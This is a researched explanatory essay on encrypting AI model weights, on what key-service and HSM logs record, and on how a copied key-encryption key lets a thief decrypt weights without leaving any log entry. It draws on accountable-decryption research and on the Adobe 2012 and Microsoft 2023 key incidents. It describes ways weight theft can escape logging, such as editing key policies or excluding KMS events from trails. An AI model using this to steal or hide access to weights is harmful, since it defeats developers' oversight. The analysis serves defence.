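# Encryption keys that leave hardware protection, and what this does to the log of model-weight decryptions

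## How model weights are encrypted and who holds the key

An AI developer can encrypt a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and keep the key inside a tamper-resistant device that records each use. That record is a complete list of the weights' decryptions only while no usable copy of the key exists outside the device. Such copies can arise in ordinary ways. The device's settings may permit export, administrators make backups, failing programs write their memory to disk, engineers move diagnostic files to debugging systems, and key services deliberately release keys to other machines. The main public case is the theft of a Microsoft signing key, which the company disclosed in 2023. How the thieves got the key has not been proven.

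### The weights and their size

A large language model runs as a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes model weights as "multi-terabyte".

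Stealing weights means copying a file. The developer still has the original and nothing stops working, so the theft can easily go unnoticed. Anyone with the copy and enough computing hardware can run the model privately, beyond the developer's monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures the company adopted with Claude Opus 4, centres on this danger. Once the weights are stolen, the refusals trained into the model are little help, because access to the weights allows the removal of most safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025).

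Large weight files take time to steal. Copying two terabytes over a network takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second and more than eighteen days at ten megabits per second. Anthropic therefore limits outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights, and hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief could hardly finish before someone noticed. A modern encryption key is only 32 bytes long, too small for any bandwidth limit to catch. Once the weights are encrypted, their security depends mostly on protecting the key, though a thief still needs both the key and the encrypted weights.

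The weights also cannot stay encrypted all the time, because a computer needs the actual numbers to run the model. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of serving AI models. Every machine that runs the model therefore needs a key to decrypt the weights, and must hold them in readable form for as long as it runs.

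### Hardware security modules, key services and envelopes

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device, often a card in a server or a box in a rack, that stores keys and performs operations with them. A program sends the HSM data and the name of a key, and receives the result. Under restrictive settings, the key never leaves the HSM in usable form. Laboratories test such devices against FIPS 140-2, a US government standard with four levels. At Level 3, the device must, among other things, detect attempts to open it and respond by erasing its unencrypted keys.

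A large system that uses HSMs needs a way to decide which of several thousand machines and employees may use which key. A key management service (KMS), usually with HSMs behind it, does this. It takes requests over the network, checks each one against a policy, uses the key if the policy permits and logs the request. According to *Nitro System security in context*, AWS customers can control their keys through AWS's KMS or manage them in HSMs validated to Level 3. A poorly implemented KMS may leak keys, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that good implementations never do, and that they restrict callers to a small set of defined operations, such as "decrypt".

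Nobody wants to push two terabytes through an HSM, and key services generally accept only small inputs anyway. The standard way round this is envelope encryption, which uses two keys:

- The data key encrypts the weight file. An ordinary processor does this work, quickly.
- The key-encryption key, which normally stays in the HSM, encrypts the data key. Engineers call this wrapping, and the reverse unwrapping.

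The developer stores the wrapped data key alongside the encrypted file. The HSM needs to process only the 32-byte data key, however large the model is.

### One weight file, from encryption to use

A model with a trillion parameters might have a two-terabyte weight file. After training, the developer runs a provisioning program that requests a new data key from the KMS. In a common arrangement, the KMS returns this key in two forms, one plain and one wrapped. The program encrypts the file with the plain copy, saves the wrapped copy and erases the plain one from memory. The cipher is often AES-256 in GCM mode, which also makes any later change to the file detectable. GCM can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in a single message, so the program has to split this file into at least 30 pieces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to make a cipher's usage limits a practical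 concern, especially if a developer encrypts many models under one key.

The unencrypted original still exists at this stage, and a thief would prefer it to the encrypted copy. For models that need the strongest protection, the paper describes two remedies. The developer can harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version exists, or carry out the final training steps inside protected hardware so that no unencrypted copy ever exists outside it.

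The encrypted file then goes into ordinary cloud storage. It is unreadable without the key, and the reference design in the paper accepts weaker security for it than for the machines that will decrypt it. However, someone who stole the file this year could keep it and decrypt it years later if the KMS were compromised.

Some time afterwards a server starts up to run the model. In the reference design the serving program runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor or accelerator whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. The program contains no secrets of the developer's. It must not, since its code is open to inspection and anyone could dig them out. What happens next goes in this order:

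1. The program fetches the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key from storage, with the help of ordinary software on the host machine.
2. It opens an encrypted connection to the KMS, which sits outside the server, and sends the wrapped data key.
3. It also sends an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about the code it is running. The attestation includes a public key made for this exchange.
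4. The KMS checks the attestation, unwraps the data key, encrypts it again under the program's public key and sends it back.
5. The program recovers the data key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads the model.

The key-encryption key stays in the KMS throughout, but the data key leaves it by design, and every server that loads the model holds an unencrypted copy of the data key in memory, at least briefly.

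### Permission in place of knowledge

When the key is stored in a file, anyone who knows it can decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a KMS changes the requirement to "having authorization in the KMS API policy", the rules that govern who may call the service. An engineer without that authorization can't read the weights, even with full access to the storage system and a complete encrypted copy.

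Giving customers permission to use a key, rather than the key itself, lets the owner withdraw access later. In an example on the AWS blog, a model's owner shares an encrypted model with customers through KMS permissions. The post recommends a licensing system that can remove one customer's access immediately. Removing access blocks that customer's next request but doesn't affect a data key that a machine has already received.

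The policy is also now worth attacking. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over the administrator account of a developer that uses Amazon's cloud. The intruder locates the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, edits the policy to grant themselves decryption rights and asks the KMS to decrypt. This works without leaking the key or breaking the cipher. Anyone who can edit the policy can therefore in effect decrypt the weights, even if the developer doesn't consider them a keyholder.

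Who holds the key depends on where the developer puts the KMS. The paper considers three places. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own KMS, in the developer's account on the same cloud that runs the model. The provider's equipment then holds the key, and the developer's policy governs its use. This is fine if the developer trusts the provider, but the provider has physical and network access to the service and could technically bypass the policy.

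A developer that does not want to extend that trust can run its own KMS on its own machine. An intruder in the cloud account then cannot edit the policy, but the developer has to do difficult engineering, including checking attestations correctly, where a mistake could release the key to a malicious program. Alternatively, the KMS can run inside the TEE with the serving program, so that the key is created there and never leaves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, defines five security levels for weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret the top two, which are meant for attackers up to the most capable states, as effectively requiring the KMS to run inside the TEE. This is also difficult to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key.

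### What the key service writes down

In all three arrangements, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise the developer to log every use of the KMS to decrypt weights, so that it can track down illicit uses. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline by default and connecting it only when a server needs to load the model, so that unexpected requests would usually fail.

Key services differ in the details, but a typical log entry for an unwrapping request contains:

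- the caller, meaning the account or role whose credentials the request carried, often with a network address
- the key, by its identifier and never by its value
- the time of the request
- the operation, such as "decrypt" or "generate data key", and usually whether the service allowed it

Some services also record details such as a label that ties the request to a particular model file, or the code fingerprint from the attestation. An investigator can use such entries to establish that a given role unwrapped the data key for a given model at 3:12 on a Sunday morning, and can then ask why.

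The log entry records a request to the KMS. The serving program then decrypts the weights on its own machine with the data key, without involving the KMS. One entry may correspond to a single decryption, to fifty if the program keeps the data key in memory and reuses it, or to none if the server crashes a second after the reply arrives. If the developer encrypted several files under the same data key, one entry covers access to all of them. The log therefore counts data-key releases, and this count matches the number of decryptions only if each program uses the key once and then erases it.

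The KMS also cannot record what happens to the data key or the weights after it replies. A program that copies either one to another machine leaves the same log entry as a program that doesn't. The caller field names only an account, so an intruder with stolen credentials appears under the rightful user's name. The address or time of the request may look odd to someone reviewing the log. But if a thousand servers each reload the model once a week, they produce a thousand legitimate entries a week, and one more does not stand out by itself. If someone decrypts the weights with a copy of the key obtained elsewhere, the KMS receives no request and writes no entry.

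### What developers have disclosed

Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described only part of how they handle these keys in practice. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is the most specific. It says that, for models developed on Amazon's own cloud, the company stores model data and intermediate training checkpoints under AES-256 GCM, with data keys backed by its KMS, which it describes as certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. This is envelope encryption backed by certified hardware. Amazon also says that staff must belong to a restricted permission group and use a hardware login token to access model systems or data. It does not say in that passage who may edit the key policy or how long a plaintext data key stays in a server's memory.

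OpenAI says that it encrypts model weights but gives little detail about how. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, the protections for unreleased weights include encryption in storage and in transit, approval by more than one person and detailed logging. The company does not disclose who holds the keys, whether they stay inside an HSM, or whether "detailed logging" covers individual uses of a key. In August 2026, when it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had critical hacking abilities, OpenAI announced stricter controls. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among them but does not elaborate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a longer account published eleven days later, covers isolation and monitoring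 but does not mention weight encryption. In an undated statement on partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI promises "hardware-backed security" and "strong cryptographic safeguards", but these terms are too general to show what arrangement it uses.

Anthropic has published more about access to weights than about keys. Its 2025 account mentions encryption in general terms, as one of several network security measures, but describes its two-party control in some detail. An employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical token, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls on weight security, and encryption of the weights is not one of them. The "hardware security keys" on that list are staff login tokens and are not used to decrypt files. According to the blog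 commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's August 2026 risk report also has a weight-security appendix.

The absence of encryption from a list of highlights is not evidence that Anthropic does not encrypt. The October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also does not mention weight-encryption keys, but Anthropic explains there that it has redacted parts of the public text, partly out of a reasonable concern about telling attackers too much about its current protections. The joint paper with Pattern Labs sets out design principles and does not state that Anthropic serves its models this way. In these statements, none of the three companies discloses whether its key-encryption keys can leave their hardware, which is what an outsider would most need to know to judge how far to trust a clean log.

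## Why a copied key makes decryption invisible to the log

A developer that keeps its key-encryption key in an HSM would like to say that nobody can decrypt the weights without causing an entry in the key service's log. This claim is the logging guarantee. If it holds, an investigator who reads the whole log knows every occasion on which the key service handed out the means to read the weights. It rests on three premises:

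1. The key works only inside the HSM, because no usable copy of it exists anywhere else.
2. The HSM, or the key service in front of it, logs every use of the key.
3. The log is intact, with every entry still there and unaltered.

The guarantee follows from envelope encryption. The developer stores the data key only in wrapped form, so if the key-encryption key works only inside the HSM, anyone who wants the data key has to send a request there. That request adds an entry to the log, and the entry stays there. The guarantee covers only encrypted copies of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may defeat the weights' confidentiality, and reading an unencrypted backup requires no key.

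Now suppose someone has a copy of the key-encryption key. The first premise is then false, but the other two are still true. The cipher gives the same result on a laptop as in an HSM, so the thief can unwrap the data key with free software and then decrypt the weights. The HSM still logs every operation it performs with the key, and nobody has altered the log. An auditor will find every entry present and may be able to match each one to an approved job. But the thief's decryption happens outside the HSM and leaves no entry, so the auditor would be wrong to conclude that nobody else had decrypted the weights.

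### Logging and log integrity in practice

A developer can check its settings and its log to see whether the service logs every use of the key and whether the log is intact, though it may have to turn on the necessary features. AWS's CloudTrail service logs all calls to the KMS by default, including every "decrypt". Because these events can be so numerous, AWS lets customers exclude them from a trail, the stored record of such calls. The exclusion covers all KMS events at once, and the customer cannot recover the excluded events later. To reduce costs, AWS even suggests excluding high-volume services such as the KMS "if they aren't essential for your compliance needs". A developer that did this to its only trail would lose its lasting record of who used the key.

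Google Cloud, by contrast, does not log decryption requests by default. Its *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classifies these requests as data access. *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that data-access logs can be quite large and are off until the customer enables them, except for BigQuery. Google Cloud always logs changes to a key's access policy, which belong to a different category. A developer that kept the defaults would therefore have a record of who changed the policy but not of who used the key.

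HSMs can have similar gaps. Entrust's *Audit Logging*, part of the manual for its nShield HSMs, explains that the log leaves out the use of a key to sign or decrypt unless the operator turns on logging for that key. The operator must also choose audit logging when first setting up a group of HSMs, and can't add it later. But if an HSM loses its clock, it blocks every command that would need a log entry until someone restores the time.

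Protecting the entries after the service writes them is a separate task. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes a feature that uses hashes and digital signatures to show whether anyone has modified or deleted a log file since delivery. Entrust's HSMs sign each batch of entries with a key unique to the device and number the entries consecutively. After an abnormal shutdown, the size of a gap in the numbers is the maximum number of entries that could be missing, but there may be none missing.

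Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* defines what a tamper-evident log must prove when the auditors do not trust whoever runs it. The logger must prove that individual logged events are still present and that the current log is consistent with its earlier versions. Both proofs cover only events that reached the log. If a thief uses a copied key to decrypt the weights on a laptop, the log never receives that event, so the proofs still succeed and the auditors learn nothing about the theft.

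Turning off or damaging a log also tends to leave a trace in it. On AWS, the command that excludes KMS events from a trail creates its own log entry, and on an Entrust HSM, lost entries leave a gap in the numbering. Decrypting with a copied key outside the hardware leaves no such trace. At most, the log may show how the key left the hardware, for example through a permitted export.

### Entries count releases of data keys

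Even when the key-encryption key has never left the HSM, the log records only releases of data keys. According to AWS's *Generate data keys*, the KMS "does not store, manage, or track your data keys". The guarantee is therefore, at most, that every decryption depends on at least one logged release. The data key may have been released months earlier, to a different machine, for a legitimate purpose.

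The entries also may not identify which data key the caller unwrapped. According to AWS's *Decrypt*, the entry for an unwrapping request includes neither the ciphertext that the caller sent nor the plaintext that came back. The plaintext has to be left out, because otherwise the log would contain usable data keys. But without the ciphertext, an investigator can identify the data key from the entry only if the program attached a label to the request.

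Some storage services deliberately make fewer calls to the KMS, which leaves fewer entries in its log. Amazon's S3 storage service can encrypt files itself with the help of the KMS, and it normally calls the KMS every time someone requests such a file. To save money, a customer can turn on bucket keys, a bucket being a container for stored files. S3 then obtains a short-lived key for the whole bucket and reuses it. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* puts the saving on KMS request costs at up to 99 percent. Later requests that use the bucket key don't reach the KMS, so they leave no entry in its log and the KMS doesn't check them against the key's policy. S3 fetches a bucket key at least once for each requester, so every requesting account or role should appear in the log. But the entries name only the bucket, not the file, so if a developer kept several models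 in one bucket, the log would show who had gained access to the bucket but not which model's weights they had read.

### Illustration: one model in 200 files

This example uses invented figures to show how the counting works. A model has one trillion parameters at two bytes each, or two terabytes. The developer splits the weights into 200 files of 10 gigabytes each. Each file has its own data key. A single key-encryption key, held in an HSM, wraps all 200 data keys.

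Fifty servers load the model. If each server asks the KMS to unwrap all 200 data keys, the log gains 10,000 entries. If one server unwraps the keys and passes them to the other 49, the log gains 200. If the developer had used a single data key for all the files, fifty servers asking separately would have produced 50 entries. Because the number of entries depends on how the developer arranged the keys, someone who doesn't know the arrangement can learn little from it.

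We assume that every server unwraps every key. The table compares the servers with an intruder who has taken over one server's credentials and with two thieves who work entirely offline.

| Who decrypts | What they have | Share of the weights they can read | New entries in the key log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty servers | Permission to use the KMS | 100% | 10,000 |
| Intruder | One server's permission to use the KMS | 100% | 200 |
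| First thief | The ciphertext and one data key | 0.5% | 0 |
| Second thief | The ciphertext, the wrapped data keys and the key-encryption key | 100% | 0 |

The intruder's 200 requests look like a fifty-first server starting up. A developer that keeps a separate record of server starts can still detect them, because fifty starts should produce 10,000 log entries and the log has 10,200. The same check does not detect the second thief, even after that thief has read the entire model, because the log still has exactly 10,000 entries.

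The first thief can read one file, which holds five billion of the trillion parameters. That is a real loss but not a working model, so limiting the damage is a good reason to give each file its own key. Separate keys help much less if the thief copies a server's memory while it holds all 200 data keys. Together, these keys take up 6,400 bytes and are enough to decrypt the whole model, as the key-encryption key is. A thief with the key-encryption key can also unwrap the data keys of any other model that the developer protects with it, including models the developer has yet to train.

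Both thieves also needed the ciphertext, and copying two terabytes may well show up in network monitoring or the storage system's log. This offers a useful but weaker second chance to notice the theft. Google Cloud puts reads of stored files in the same data-access log category, which is off by default. And a record that someone downloaded encrypted files doesn't show whether they could decrypt them.

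### Signatures need a recipient

An escaped signing key also lets a thief work without the HSM, but a signature is useful only when somebody else checks it. The thief has to present a forged login token to the service it is meant to fool, or get a program with a forged signature onto the computers that are meant to trust it. Either way, another party receives evidence and may notice that something is wrong. The theft of Microsoft's signing key was discovered this way, after a customer noticed unusual access to its email. If the key's owner obtains a forged signature, the owner can check the HSM's log for a matching entry. If the HSM logs every signature and the log is intact, a valid signature without an entry means that the key has escaped.

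Recipients can also reject every signature that comes without proof of a log entry. Google's Chrome browser checks website certificates in a similar way, using public logs. Under such a rule, even a thief with the signing key must leave a record to use it.

No such rule is possible for decryption, because there is no recipient to enforce it. The thief decrypts the weights on a private machine, which does not need a network connection, and keeps the result.

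In 2012 intruders obtained valid signatures from Adobe, apparently without taking the signing key. On 27 September Adobe (2012) announced that it knew of two malicious utilities that appeared to have valid Adobe signatures. One extracts password hashes from Windows, and the other appeared to be a malicious add-on for web servers. The utilities consisted of three signed files, timestamped on the evenings of 25 and 26 July, about nine weeks before the announcement.

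Esler (2012), in *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, a diary entry for the security organisation SANS, quotes Adobe's blog post on the incident. By Adobe's account, the intruders first got into a different Adobe machine and from there reached a build server, which turns source code into finished programs and requests signatures for them. The server's configuration didn't meet Adobe's standards, and the company's normal checks had missed this. The server's only right over the signing system was to request signatures, which the intruders did through the same protocol that Adobe used for its real software. Adobe found malware on the server and forensic evidence linking the server to the signing of the utilities. It also said that the private key "was not extracted from the HSM".

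That is Adobe's own finding, published while the investigation was still going on. Adobe did not say whether the forensic evidence included the signing service's log. Esler, who knew and trusted Brad Arkin at Adobe, still cautioned that outsiders did not know the extent of the damage. If the finding is right, the intruders could sign files only while they could reach Adobe's signing service, and Adobe ended the misuse by shutting that service down. With a copy of the key, they could have kept signing after the shutdown, and recipients would have had to rely on revocation alone. Adobe revoked the certificate on 4 October for all software signed with it after 10 July.

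Adobe seems to have learned of the misuse from the signed files themselves. In a blog post that Walton (2012) reposted to a mailing list in *Speaking of Code Signing*, Adobe wrote that it had recently received the two utilities and began investigating once it had verified the signatures. An intruder who hijacked a server to unwrap data keys would leave the same sort of evidence inside the company, but nobody would later send the developer a suspicious file, so the developer would have to find the requests by searching its own log.

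### Decryption that has to leave evidence

Some researchers have tried to build systems for what they call accountable decryption, in which nobody can decrypt anything without leaving evidence that others can check. *Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) begins with an example from Ryan's teenage years. Before going out for the evening, Ryan would leave a sealed envelope at home with an explanation of where to and with whom. Ryan's parents could open it in an emergency, and if they hadn't, the unbroken seal proved it.

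Ryan observes that if someone has both a ciphertext and its key, it is impossible to detect whether they decrypt it, and concludes that a hardware device has to guard the key and control its use. In Ryan's design, the key never leaves this device, and the device decrypts only when it receives proof that the request is already in a log.

The log is a Merkle tree. Its maintainer computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each entry, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single root hash remains. Any change to any entry changes the root. The device stores only the latest root hash it has seen, H. Someone who wants to decrypt a set of ciphertexts proceeds as follows:

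1. They ask the device for H.
2. They enter their set of requests, R, in the log, which then has a new root hash, H′.
3. They obtain two proofs from the log's maintainer. The first, π, shows that R is in the log with root H′. The second, ρ, shows that this log extends the one with root H, with nothing removed or altered.
4. They send R, H′, π and ρ to the device.
5. The device checks both proofs, performs the decryptions and replaces H with H′.

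The proofs are small enough that a simple device can check a log far too large for it to store. In a log of 10,000 entries, a proof that one entry is present takes about 14 hashes. The log's maintainer also needs no special trust, because dropping or altering an old entry would make the second proof fail.

Ryan's device improves considerably on an ordinary key service because it stops decrypting if logging stops. AWS KMS keeps unwrapping keys even when an administrator has excluded KMS events from the trail. The device's log can also hold a hash of each ciphertext, so the ciphertexts' owner can tell exactly which ones someone has decrypted. A model developer could use these hashes to match each log entry to a particular wrapped data key.

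Ryan points out that in the basic version, a dishonest maintainer could keep two logs, show one to the device and the other to the users, and extend each of them correctly. The users would see a log with no decryptions in it. To prevent this, the device also signs its current root hash together with an unpredictable value, such as the date and that day's closing figure from a stock exchange. This value proves that the signature is recent, and the users can check that the root hash fits the log they have been watching. If anyone denies them access to the device or to the log, Ryan advises them to assume that the agreement on accountability has broken down.

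None of this helps once a key has been copied out of the device. Ryan says that the person decrypting cannot avoid leaving evidence unless they can break the device. But a permitted export or a careless backup of the key would defeat the protocol just as thoroughly, because anyone with the copy could decrypt without giving the device the proof it requires. Ryan also asks who should manufacture the device, and suggests an international coalition of companies with reputations to protect.

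Later work has mostly changed what serves as the device. In a thesis, Severinsen built a prototype using Intel's Software Guard Extensions, a TEE in ordinary processors, so that the protocol no longer needed special hardware. *DECIM*, by Yu, Ryan and Cremers, applies a related idea to messaging. It changes keys automatically and requires uses of a key to be recorded in an append-only log, which the owner of a phone or computer can check for misuse. Changing keys often makes sense for messages because new ones keep arriving, but a stolen copy of encrypted weights stays under its old key whatever the developer does afterwards.

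The most complete treatment is *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical*, by Li, Li, Ryan and colleagues (2023). They require an ideal system to always detect and punish people who decrypt against the rules, and never wrongly accuse those who follow them. They concede that someone who decrypts on their own machine can do so silently, so they give the key to a trustee. In their system, PORTEX, the trustee is a TEE that supplies the key on request and records evidence of doing so. With 300,000 log entries, a decryption takes about 5.5 milliseconds, and a user can identify a malicious decryptor within 69 milliseconds.

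Li and colleagues don't fully trust TEEs, because researchers have broken several, so they add two protections. The TEE holds only part of the key and the user holds the rest, so an attacker who breaks the TEE does not get the complete key. Users can also test whether the TEE is compromised, which takes 4.3 milliseconds. Splitting the key makes theft from the TEE much harder, and a developer could reasonably do the same with a key-encryption key. But the parts must be combined somewhere for decryption, and anyone who copies the complete key there can use it again without the TEE.

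Li and colleagues list detecting leaked keys among the benefits of accountable decryption, because unexpected log entries can alert the owner. This works when a thief has stolen the credentials for making requests but still needs the trusted hardware to answer them. A thief who has the complete key can decrypt without making requests, so no unexpected entries appear in the log.

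## The theft of Microsoft's signing key, disclosed in 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. It used login tokens that it had signed itself, which Microsoft's mail service accepted because the group had a copy of one of Microsoft's signing keys. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US government panel of officials and private-sector experts, interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft. It learned much about how the group used the key and how one victim noticed the intrusion, but not how the group got the key.

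Microsoft called the group Storm-0558 and renamed it Antique Typhoon in August 2024. In a technical analysis of 14 July 2023, Microsoft (2023) judged with moderate confidence that the group is based in China and wrote that its methods fit espionage. The Board dates the group's activity to about 2000. Google has linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and to the 2011 theft of authentication secrets from the security company RSA. The Aurora intruders tried to learn how companies managed the keys behind their login systems and which engineers had worked on the login code.

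### A key past its retirement date

When someone signs in to webmail, an identity service checks who they are and issues a token, a statement that identifies them to other services. The identity service signs the token with a private key, and the mail service checks the signature with the matching public key, which the identity service publishes. In 2023, Microsoft's mail service did not separately check whether the identity service had issued the token, so someone with the private key could write a token in another person's name and read that person's mail.

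Microsoft ran two identity systems with separate keys. One served consumers with Outlook.com and Hotmail accounts. The other, Azure Active Directory (now Entra ID), served businesses and governments. The stolen key was a consumer key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

The consumer system's design was more than 20 years old, and staff had to rotate, or replace, its signing keys by hand. Microsoft had automated this in the enterprise system and planned to do the same for the consumer system, but had not done so before the intrusion. According to the Board, the company planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed this because of unforeseen difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems. That year, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys. It also had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams how old their active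 keys were.

In July 2023, Microsoft described the stolen key as "inactive". Its systems were no longer supposed to sign new tokens with the key, but its services still accepted any signature made with it. The Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys by hand, finished the move to automatic rotation or set up alerts for ageing keys.

### The intrusion of 2021

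Storm-0558 had already been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. Microsoft had completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G and advanced networking company, in April 2020. Microsoft believes the group had compromised an Affirmed engineer's device before the purchase. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the compromised device could connect to its network. The group captured an authentication token and replayed it to impersonate the engineer.

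During this intrusion the group opened various documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. Microsoft assessed that the group was looking for information about identity systems and the management of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also believes it reached sensitive authentication and identity data.

Microsoft told the Board that the 2021 intrusion was probably connected to the events of 2023, because it is the only other known time that Storm-0558 got into the company's network. This is a fairly weak reason, since a group that has tried to steal login secrets since at least 2009 may have got in at other times without being noticed. The Board also found that Microsoft has no direct evidence linking the two intrusions.

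### How a consumer key opened enterprise mail

A consumer key should open only consumer accounts. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), a post of 6 September 2023, the separation broke down over several years:

1. In September 2018, Microsoft began to publish the public keys of both identity systems in one place, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account.
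2. An application using the combined list now had to make two checks: that the signature was valid, and that the key belonged to the right identity system for the account. Microsoft updated its documentation to explain this.
3. Microsoft also supplied developers with a code library for checking signatures. It did not update the library to make the second check automatically.
4. In 2022, Microsoft's mail system started to use the combined list. Its developers assumed that the library made both checks, and did not add the missing one.

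From then on, the mail system would accept a request for enterprise email with a token signed by a consumer key. If the group already had the key in 2021, it could not have used the key to open enterprise mail until this change. The Board reports that Microsoft doesn't know when the group discovered the flaw and speculates that the group found it by trial and error.

After getting in with a forged token, the group requested an access token for the mailbox from Outlook's web interface. A second flaw let the group get new access tokens by presenting old ones, which made it easier to stay in. Microsoft found scripts that the group could use with these tokens to download messages, attachments and whole conversations.

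### Whose mail the group read

By the Board's count, the group got into the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon, as well as four foreign government entities. The intrusion came shortly before Secretary of State Antony Blinken travelled to Beijing, and several of the first State Department victims were helping to prepare the trip.

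The group could have read far more mail than it did, because the key and the validation flaw together gave access to essentially any mailbox in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded that the key could also sign tokens for many other types of application. Microsoft told the Board it was confident, based on extensive log analysis and direct tracking of the group, that the group had used the key only against Exchange Online. Microsoft thinks the group deliberately kept to a few targets to lower the risk of detection.

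Microsoft dates the first use of forged tokens to 15 May 2023. The Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because that date depended on logs normally kept for 30 days.

### The State Department's own alarm

Exchange Online's MailItemsAccessed log can record each time a person or program opens an item in a mailbox. In 2023, only customers who paid for a premium licence could see this log. The State Department had one, and its security team had used the log to write its own detection rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi". The team tracked which applications normally opened the department's mailboxes so that it could set alerts for departures from that pattern.

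On 15 June the team noticed anomalies in access to the mail system, and the next day the rule produced several alerts. According to the Board, the activity could have passed for normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The team rated the alert as moderate but investigated anyway, and contacted Microsoft the same day. By 19 June it had confirmed that an intruder had accessed six State Department accounts, and it later found seven more.

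Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion. The Board judged that the company could probably have stopped or detected it by setting up alerts for tokens that didn't match the way its own systems generate them. Few of the other victims, if any, had the licence that State had. On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department had also been breached. Microsoft then turned on detailed logging for Commerce, but this recorded only new activity, and it had not collected the earlier data.

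The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later recreated the group's method of downloading email, but not the forged token, because it did not have the key. From this exercise, CISA assessed that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. The log therefore worked, but most victims could not see it, and few organisations that could see it analysed it in detail.

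Investigators found the theft through a log of opened mail, not a log of the key's use. Storm-0558 returned to Microsoft's servers for weeks to read new mail, and each visit was another chance for someone to notice. A thief who wants a model's weights needs to copy the encrypted files only once, which leaves fewer chances to notice.

### How Microsoft recognised the forgeries

Microsoft at first wrongly assumed a more ordinary attack, in which the group stole genuine tokens, most probably with malware on customers' devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice and spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as possible, particularly iPhones and other iOS devices.

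Microsoft compared the credentials in use inside Exchange Online with the logs of its enterprise identity system and found no matching tokens, which meant that someone was presenting tokens Microsoft had no record of issuing. Its analysts then considered whether the group had stolen an enterprise signing key. On 26 June they found that the tokens were signed with the 2016 consumer key.

Once investigators knew this, they could easily pick out the forgeries. No Microsoft system signs enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so they could find the group's requests by searching for that combination. Microsoft had also stopped using the key but had failed to withdraw it, which made the intrusion possible. As the Board explains, Microsoft's identity system was not signing anything with the key, so every signature made with it had to be malicious. If the group had stolen a key in daily use and used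 it on the accounts it was meant for, investigators would have had to separate the forged tokens from a mass of genuine ones.

Microsoft then shut the group out in stages. By its account, it closed the flaw that let the group renew access tokens on 26 June, blocked Outlook's web service from accepting tokens signed with the stolen key on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June, and blocked the key's use for all affected consumer customers on 3 July. The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but this is hard to reconcile with the Board's statement that the company discovered the key's role on 26 June.

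The group kept trying to use the key after it stopped working, and Microsoft learned more about the group's earlier activity from those attempts. The group also turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Microsoft inferred from this that the group had no other working signing key. That inference is reasonable, but the Board still lists the possible theft of other keys and sensitive data as unresolved.

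All these records showed how the group had used the key, but the Board found that Microsoft lacked the logs or other forensic data to determine how or when the key was stolen. The theft could have happened at any time from the key's creation in 2016 to the spring of 2023.

### The crash-dump account of September 2023

By the end of 27 June, Microsoft was highly confident that a key had been stolen. It drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider who took the key during its creation and a quantum computer able to break the underlying cryptography. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did.

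On 6 September 2023, Microsoft announced that its technical investigation had concluded, and published an explanation. The company has since corrected parts of it. As first published, it went as follows:

1. In April 2021 a system that signed consumer tokens crashed and wrote a crash dump, a file with a snapshot of the failed program's memory.
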